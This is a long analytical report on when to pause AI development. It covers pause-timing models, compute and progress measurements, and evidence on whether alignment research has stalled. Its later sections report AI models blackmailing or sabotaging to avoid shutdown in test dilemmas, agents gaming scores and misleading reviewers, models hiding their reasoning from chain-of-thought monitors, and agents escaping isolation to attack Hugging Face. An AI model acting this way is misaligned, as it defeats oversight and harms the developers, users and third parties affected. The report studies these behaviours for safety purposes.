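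The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until at least month 31.8, but if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start. If a country needs two months to restart after discovering a breach, cooperation ends earlier, in month 10.9. If the agreement also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this, it lasts until month 25.5. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at the assumed monitoring cost. Gan treats compute growth as given, so the game leaves out the most direct remedy, which is for the two countries to limit new chips as well.

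The example is less reassuring than "self-sustaining" suggests, for two reasons. First, with a 32% chance of discovery, 68% of attempts to cheat would succeed. To cut that to 10% even at the start of the pause, the countries would need about 0.19 findings per month, more than three times what they are willing to pay for. Second, the payoffs assume a race much less deadly than the one in Gan's own scenario. If both governments believed that racing carried an 80% risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Cooperation would then be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race more survivable. If the risk of full-speed development were 25%, governments would have less reason to cooperate, and the agreement would last only until month 0.1.

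Two countries can still race under a well-monitored agreement, because each will advance if it expects the other to. With enough monitoring, the game therefore resembles Carlsmith's stag hunt.

### Counting the people who die in the meantime

Gan's models count the services that customers lose during a delay, but not the people who die of illness and old age. These deaths are central to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Bostrom counts only people alive today and asks what would give them the longest and best lives. Without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. He assumes that medicine developed with superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

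On these assumptions, launching superintelligence now rather than never raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. The threshold is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33%.

The more useful question is how long to wait while safety improves. Let p be the risk if developers launched today, r the rate at which safety research reduces it, a the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40) and b the rate with it (1/1,400). The delay that maximises expected life-years is

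**t = (1/r) × ln[p(a + r) / (a − b)]**

or zero if the expression in square brackets is less than one. With an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives no delay at all if research lowers the risk by 1% a year. The best delay is 8.8 years if the risk falls by 5% a year, 9.4 years at 10%, 3.9 years at 50% and 1.7 years at 90%. When progress is very slow, people die while waiting for an improvement that hardly comes, and when it is very fast the work is soon done. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and progress is somewhere in between.

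If safety research had stalled permanently, it would be best to launch immediately unless the risk was above 97%, in which case it would be best never to launch. Most people who worry about stalled research draw the opposite conclusion. The disagreement is partly about whether the stall would be permanent, since advocates of a pause usually expect some other line of research to succeed eventually, and partly about whose lives count.

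The results also depend on how people value their future. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the basic formula gives a delay of eight months. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the centuries of extra life count for less and the delay grows to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. If people are averse to gambling with the years they already have, the best launch date moves later again.

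Bostrom's most detailed models separate the time before developers can build superintelligence from the time after they can build it but before they deploy it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help with their work. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress and then a long slowdown. The best plan is often to pause for some months or a few years once the system exists but before wide deployment. In several scenarios, it is also best to speed up beforehand to reach this productive phase sooner. Bostrom summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version of the model, developers run a new safety test each time the risk has fallen by a further 20%. They launch soon if the tests go well and wait longer if the system keeps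 failing.

This is nearly the reverse of Gan's main result, where the best pause starts on the first day. The two disagree mainly about the danger of a powerful system that nobody has fully deployed. In Bostrom's models, the AI catastrophe can happen only at launch, so developers can safely study a finished system for as long as they like. He considers that the world might become more dangerous around that time, but even doubling the ordinary death rate shortens the best pause only modestly. In Gan's model, a running system is a danger every month, and near the end of the takeoff period this danger outweighs anything researchers could learn. The value of Bostrom's late pause therefore depends on how well developers can contain the system while they study it.

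### The replies to Bostrom

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing ahead, and calls such accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper accepts its arithmetic but thinks it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The critic expects people to quote the surgery metaphor in favour of acceleration and ignore the disclaimer that the paper supports no particular policy. Bostrom replies in the same discussion that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people. He treats that view as one component of a more plausible one, worth examining separately. In the forum version of the paper, he says he had also planned to analyse timing from the standpoint of minimising existential risk, but left this for future work that might never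 appear.

The optimal wait can be much longer if only threats to humanity as a whole count against delay. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which both Gan and Bostrom cite, weighs the risk of launching against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits, leaving out the ordinary death rate. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. Bostrom's formula, which counts ordinary deaths, has developers launch after 9.4 years, when the risk is still about 19%. With Carlsmith's guess of 0.1% a year for existential risks other than AI, maximising humanity's chance of survival means waiting about 38 years, until the risk is just under 1%. Binder was nonetheless surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Both calculations are coherent, and no measurement of AI could settle which one a government should use.

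Häggström's reading fits the slogan better than it fits the models, several of which give delays that would count as radical in today's politics. If the risk starts at 75% and research reduces it by 8.3% a month, as in Gan's example, Bostrom's basic formula gives a delay of about 3.4 years. That is more than three times as long as Gan's leader can pause alone, and longer than the 18.9 months that the agreement in the example lasts. The comparison is rough, because Gan's 75% covers the whole takeoff period rather than a single launch. Still, with research that productive, even someone who considers only existing people would want a longer pause than rivalry allows.

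### Which assumptions reverse the advice

Gan's case for pausing early depends on knowledge from weaker models carrying over to stronger ones. If much of that knowledge stops applying while research becomes more productive, it is better to pause later. If researchers learn nothing during an early pause, it helps only if catching up quickly afterward is no more dangerous per step than slower progress, which is doubtful. The case for a long mutual pause fails if the follower remains dangerous after the leader has finished, or if monitoring costs twice as much as assumed. In Bostrom's model, the best pause is late and short, but it becomes very long if future generations count, and a late, short pause loses its appeal if developers can't contain the system they are studying.

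Month 12.8 counts from the day AI fully automates software engineering, and month 18.9 from the start of an agreement. Neither model gives a calendar date for those events, so the results aren't calendar deadlines, despite their precision. Both of Gan's papers rest on the same judgements by the AI Futures Project, so they don't confirm each other. Some results are less sensitive to those judgements. The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same even if the risk at full speed is 5% instead of 75%, provided that regulators tighten the ceiling in proportion. But the thresholds are fractions of a productivity figure that Gan derived from the assumed effect of a pause, and calibrating the model can't replace the missing measurement of how much safety research reduces the danger.

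## Measurements of how fast a pause is becoming harder to enforce

To turn deadlines like Gan's into calendar dates, governments would need to know how much compute a dangerous system takes, who has that much, how close rivals are and how much of the research AI systems already do. Researchers have measured some of these fairly well. By most of these measures, enforcement appears to be getting harder, but estimates of how fast vary widely.

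### The compute that a given capability needs

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) is the usual source for estimates of algorithmic progress. It uses more than 200 language model results on text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023, and separates the gains due to extra compute from those due to better methods. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is roughly a threefold fall each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

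If the compute needed to train a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 in about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1). A law that covers only training runs above 10^26 operations would not cover an equally capable system trained then.

More efficient training may already have weakened one proposed limit. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The upper limit was slightly below what some well-known models had used, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24. If the computation needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, developers could have trained an equally capable model within the limit from about April 2026. Scher and colleagues warned that models trained at the limit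 might be much more capable by the time an agreement took effect.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests that an expert panel should keep revising the compute threshold, lowering it whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. It cites the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's compute thresholds without full parliamentary approval. Such revisions could keep up with progress that regulators know about, but companies have little reason to disclose their best methods. Each reduction would also bring smaller computing centres and more ordinary research under supervision.

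*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives some reason to think that small secret projects gain less from algorithmic progress than the headline rate implies. Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations on small models and surveyed the literature on others. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency, while the estimate by Ho and colleagues implies about 22,000-fold for the same years. Much of the difference came from methods that help more as training runs get larger, especially the switch to the transformer. If that pattern continues, a laboratory with a few hidden chips would benefit much less than a frontier company.

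The price of using AI is falling much faster than algorithms are improving, and people sometimes confuse the two trends. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That is the cost of using a finished model, which can also fall because chips improve or sellers accept lower margins. The estimate doesn't apply to the earlier calculation, which is about training. Cheaper use still matters, because a 13-fold fall in price lets someone who already has a dangerous model run 13 times as many copies on the same budget.

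### Where the chips are

Compute controls are plausible largely because few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and it relies on lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Inspectors could therefore start tracking new chips at a handful of factories. China has a second supply chain, in which SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei without ASML's most advanced machines. Other countries could not reliably track those chips without China's help, and controls on TSMC become less effective as SMIC produces more.

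Chips already sold are harder to track. Scher and colleagues would look for them through sales records, electricity use, inspections, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They would then ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A rough calculation shows how long that limit might hold. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, and a developer might get half of that in practice. At that rate, finishing a run of 10^26 operations in six months would take about 6,300 chips. As algorithms improve, the same capability will require fewer chips, eventually as few as 16.

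| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until a tenth of the compute is enough | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.8-fold (slow end of the estimate) | 3.9 | 10.1 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| 5.3-fold (fast end) | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 9-fold (3-fold progress at double speed) | 1.0 | 2.7 |

Nobody knows whether models start to become dangerous at 10^26 operations, and a cluster of 16 chips may lack the memory for such a model however good the algorithms are. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the times in the last column are also too short. An agreement that restricts research on algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose, would slow the decline further. On the other hand, a secret project could run for longer than six months. In two years, 16 chips could perform 10^24 operations, the most the draft agreement allows.

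The table fits reasonably well with Carlsmith's guess of a few years.

Smuggling could use up much of that time. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Even the lowest figure exceeds the 6,300 chips in the example, although the smuggled chips were probably split among many buyers, and some were weaker than an H100. The Chinese government had no wish to help enforce the American export controls that these chips escaped, but it would have its own reasons to find smuggled chips if it joined an agreement.

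Consumer hardware seems to be a smaller problem for now. Many people own graphics cards that can run a small model, but training a large one requires processors to exchange data constantly. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe connection speed as crucial for large distributed clusters. Thousands of home computers on ordinary internet lines are a poor substitute for a data centre, though better methods for training over slow connections would change that.

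### How far behind the rivals are

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They thought the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere. Epoch AI similarly estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

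Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be even closer. Epoch AI put their average lag at about three months in October 2025. The difference between the two figures isn't meaningful, because they come from separate analyses. Both cover only released models, so a company with a stronger unreleased model has a longer lead than any public comparison shows.

The lag between closed and open-weight models matters for enforcement because it is how long a capability stays within a few companies. If a government needs 18 months to make a rule binding and the lag is three months, models with the capabilities that prompted the rule could have been available for anyone to download for 15 months by the time it takes effect. With a seven-month lag, it would be 11 months. A pause could still prevent the development of stronger models, but it couldn't recall those already published.

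Measuring a lead in months can also be misleading when progress speeds up. If American companies now improve their models twice as fast as before, a rival that remains six months behind is twice as far behind in capability. This larger gap would not necessarily let the leader pause for longer, because the rival may be able to copy recent advances quickly, as the follower does in Gan's model of two countries.

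### The length of task that AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of progress towards automated research in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people took. A model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works, since models usually work several times faster than people.

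*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued for a year, time horizons would grow about tenfold.

In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 130.8 days for models since 2023, and the lower end of its confidence interval was 107 days. The November figure is equivalent to about 110 days. The trend may have sped up, but the November figure is within the uncertainty of the January estimate. METR has also changed its tasks since January, because the old set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

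The LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the older data to see how much the results depend on the human times, which sometimes come from only a few attempts. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large would shift the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by little more than four months.

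A much larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real research. METR's participants start out knowing little about a project, much like a new contractor, and computers can score their answers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon for the same models was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

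A 33-fold gap equals about five doublings. If agents' time horizon on real research work grew at METR's rate, it would reach any given length 18 months later than the benchmark suggests, which might be enough time for the unprepared government in the earlier example. If Naam is right that the horizon on real work also grows more slowly, the delay would be longer. The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. Employees may give agents tasks that nobody could complete, and Anthropic, which might be ahead, has released less data of this kind.

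Other evidence supports Naam's view that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its employees judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The models still seem weak at choosing what to study and recognising a good result. This could limit how quickly AI takes over research, but companies can speed up research without fully automating it.

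### What the companies' own data show

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. In Fortune, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misread the figure as more than three days of research output per human day. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that an agent that spends the day retrying a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery.

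OpenAI's other figures suggest a real but smaller effect. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more compute. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported in November that agents completed 46% of multi-hour research tasks on their own but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models.

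Anthropic instead counted code, and its contributors merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several economic models of research, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Other METR staff disagree with this result, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

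An experiment can isolate a model's effect on research speed better than a company's usage data can. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly given one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 achieved in about 4.4 hours what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from changing models. A single task with a clear measure of success is close to the best case for AI, so the gain in research as a whole is probably smaller.

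METR has also examined whether Anthropic's models are improving faster. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their conclusion that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, the speed-up was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It fell to 1.4-fold when they included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for this.

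Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

By contrast, Google DeepMind said in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind attributed one unusually strong model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International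 reported.

The October report is the stronger evidence for the months it covers, because it relies on a measured index, while Kavukcuoglu's remark was a general judgement. Conditions at the lab may also have changed between the two. DeepMind's steady progress and Anthropic's acceleration could both be real, since the companies use different models and organise their research differently. Even so, the fastest developer may set the deadline for pausing the whole field.

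### Gradual and sudden changes

The spread of chips, the growth of Chinese production and algorithmic progress at its recent rate all gradually make a pause harder to enforce. Governments can track these trends and respond by, for example, lowering thresholds each year or counting the chips that leave each factory. An 18-month lead time is a serious drawback under these conditions, but it need not prevent a pause if enforcement remains feasible for another five years.

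A single discovery could move that date abruptly. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed 7.2-fold. Another improvement that large would immediately take about 1.8 years off the time a country has in the threefold row of the table. The lag of open-weight models can also disappear in a day if a company publishes its best model's weights or someone steals them.

Automated research would be more disruptive, because it could speed up progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees no clear bottleneck in METR's assessment of Anthropic, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If so, a rule that takes 18 months would come too late. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the assessment as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner than Davidson had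 expected, but as weaker evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more compute. Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up shows that a shortage of compute for experiments hasn't stopped the acceleration so far, but the shortage could do so later, particularly if the best new methods only work at large scale.

A government that controls the big data centres can also slow down automated researchers if they need large experiments. But if they can make steady progress with small experiments, they might find algorithms that let a hidden cluster do the work of a data centre.

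OpenAI has provided a small-scale example of how research could continue despite such controls. In August it moved its Astra model into more secure research environments because of concern about the model's cyber capabilities. The share of the company's chips used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but work on other models grew enough to offset about 85% of the decline. OpenAI did not intend the move to reduce total research. A pause that restricted only named models would probably have a similar result, so a pause would also have to limit what companies do with the freed compute.

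Governments may also learn about a sudden change late. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later, and the time horizons it measures double in less time than that.

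## Experiments and incidents that show whether alignment research has stalled

Governments may notice a jump in AI capabilities months late, and they could take even longer to notice that alignment research has failed, because a stalled line of research can keep producing good results. Evidence from 2026 shows that researchers have made progress on the kinds of misbehaviour they can measure, but that the most capable models' reasoning has become harder to follow.

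### Signs of a stall

Whether a direction has stalled depends on when people will need it, and nobody knows that date. In practice, people have to judge from signs like these:

- A method improves results on the tests its inventors worked with, but not on other tests or on the next model.
- New models bring new kinds of misbehaviour faster than researchers get rid of the old ones.
- The tools for checking a model become less reliable, so researchers can't tell whether a method works.
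- The people who know the direction best move on to something else.

A failure on a new test can show up within days, but it takes at least two generations of models to see whether misbehaviour is outpacing the fixes. Researchers may announce a change of direction long after their doubts began.

Recent changes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, show how hard it can be to tell whether research has stalled. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had spent the past year moving from an ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer AI models to practical problems on which it can measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic. That team had long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts people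 can interpret. It now favours work likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Neither team said complete understanding was impossible, and Lindsey's main reason for the change is that safety work needs interpretability now. But the ambitious programme has probably stalled in the sense used here, because the people best placed to finish it no longer make it their main effort. The two announcements came a year apart, and each described a change that had already happened, so an official would struggle to date the stall from them.

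### Automated researchers and measurable failures

The best evidence of progress comes from an experiment in automated alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten alignment failures to fix. These included deception, telling users what they want to hear, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small open-weight models.

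Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, train the small model for about half an hour and receive a score. The score measured how much of the gap between the model's original performance and perfect performance the method had closed. It combined three to five benchmarks so that a method with no effect on one of them scored zero overall. A monitor rejected methods that used test material or copied a stronger model's answers, and an evaluator disqualified those that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

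According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The fixes mostly held when an AI auditor spent several turns trying to provoke the misbehaviour. Agents that optimised for a single benchmark didn't find methods that carried over like this.

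For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents because they could test and revise their ideas and the humans couldn't. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

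A method that works on small models may not work on large ones. In an earlier experiment in April 2026, Anthropic had agents look for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The agents far outperformed human researchers, but when Anthropic tried their best method on its production models, the gain disappeared, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

Chen and colleagues came closer to real conditions by having Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for a slightly stronger model, an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the unfinished model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive, though Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

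Automated alignment research has not stalled on measurable failures, but Chen and colleagues describe how it could. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. More dangerous failures may appear only when a model works for days at a time, and every experiment would then take much longer. Alignment research would still advance, but more slowly than capability research, which gets feedback more easily.

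### Whether training carries over to new situations

No developer can train a model on every situation it will meet, so alignment training has to generalise to situations it didn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which Claude models sometimes sabotaged a competitor's research or blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They compared several kinds of training data, measured in tokens (short pieces of text).

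| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---:|
| No extra training | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of refusals in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar refusals in which Claude also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens of such refusals with reasons | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

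The advice data, in which Claude only counsels someone else, is the least similar to the test. Yet it worked as well as a test-like dataset 28 times its size, and it produced the best results on a broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models generalise better when training includes the reasons for good behaviour. In a separate experiment, documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

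They also found that training directly on test-like cases can make a stall harder to see. This training lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the test dilemmas but not in separate audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on such cases. The model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than later Claude models did. Anyone who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved.

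Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues showed, which is that some training generalizes well.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes a weakness in each of the two main approaches to alignment. One rewards a model for acting well while it learns to complete tasks, which can fail in situations that the training didn't cover. The other, which includes the documents and stories in Anthropic's experiments, builds on what a model learned from text before it was trained on tasks. Its effect can wear off if developers later train the model hard enough on very difficult goals, because the model may learn to bend its good principles to reach them.

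In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, the improvements survived later training on tasks, but the models were much weaker than today's. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their fixes would survive extensive training of this kind. That may be the most important missing experiment, because developers also use such training to make models more capable.

Alignment training shows little sign of having stopped improving. Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September release, significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned". Both still worry about future models. Pachocki is concerned that alignment may not improve fast enough to keep up with intelligence, which would be a stall even if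 each new model behaved better than the last.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Nobody can yet predict how training will generalise, so developers have to check how their models behave. OpenAI has mainly done this by monitoring the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations called this approach promising but imperfect and urged more work on it.

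The method depends on developers leaving the reasoning alone. If training rewards only the outcome, a model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning, and another AI can read them there. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing", for three reasons:

1. Models now communicate with people, tools and other AIs while they reason. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so training pressure gets closer to the text they wanted to leave alone.
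2. Models have become better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
3. Thanks to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, models can do more without writing down any reasoning at all.

In March 2026, OpenAI still found it reassuring that models had little control over their reasoning, as shown by its title *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Six months later, according to the news site Forkast, a measure of this control had risen from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra. A model with that much control could, in principle, leave its real plans out of its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's description of a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can read Astra's chain of thought.

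Other developers and testers have seen the same thing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, based on the British government's tests of unreleased models.

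The decline will probably continue, because some of it comes from the same improvements that make models more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined each stage of a model's development. It found that models that predicted text better after pretraining could also do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain design changes. Later training on tasks could increase a model's control over its reasoning. The paper calls its measures imperfect but predicts that monitoring will get harder as models grow. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by the LessWrong user draganover, collects further evidence of the link with pretraining. If both are right, a developer might have to give up some capability to keep its models' reasoning readable.

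However, OpenAI says in its safety overview for Astra that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) compares the situation to a seesaw, with models perhaps becoming safer while they become harder to monitor.

Good behaviour in tests means less when nobody can see the reasons for it. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first seemed to show no misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations. The model had detected that it was being tested. Anthropic had also trained it on test-like dilemmas, which was another reason not to trust its perfect score.

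Automated alignment research also depends on monitoring. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had only rerun a method hoping for a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer. The monitor read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal their cheating so openly.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is the closest of the directions discussed here to having measurably stalled. Pachocki still hopes to improve it and to combine it with monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Lindsey's team is also working on such monitors. These monitors could replace the oversight that developers are losing from chain-of-thought monitoring, but it isn't clear that they will be good enough in time.

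### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face over six days.

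No one had told the agents to attack either company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that the agents were looking for ways to pass tests they couldn't solve. The 898 test problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common during an earlier training run, which had rewarded the cheating.

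Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Pachocki points out that the agents avoided manipulating people but did other things that clearly went against the spirit of their training. He treats this as a failure to generalise, in which the model followed one rule but not the principle behind it.

The test conditions may also be to blame. OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards it uses for customers. The model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

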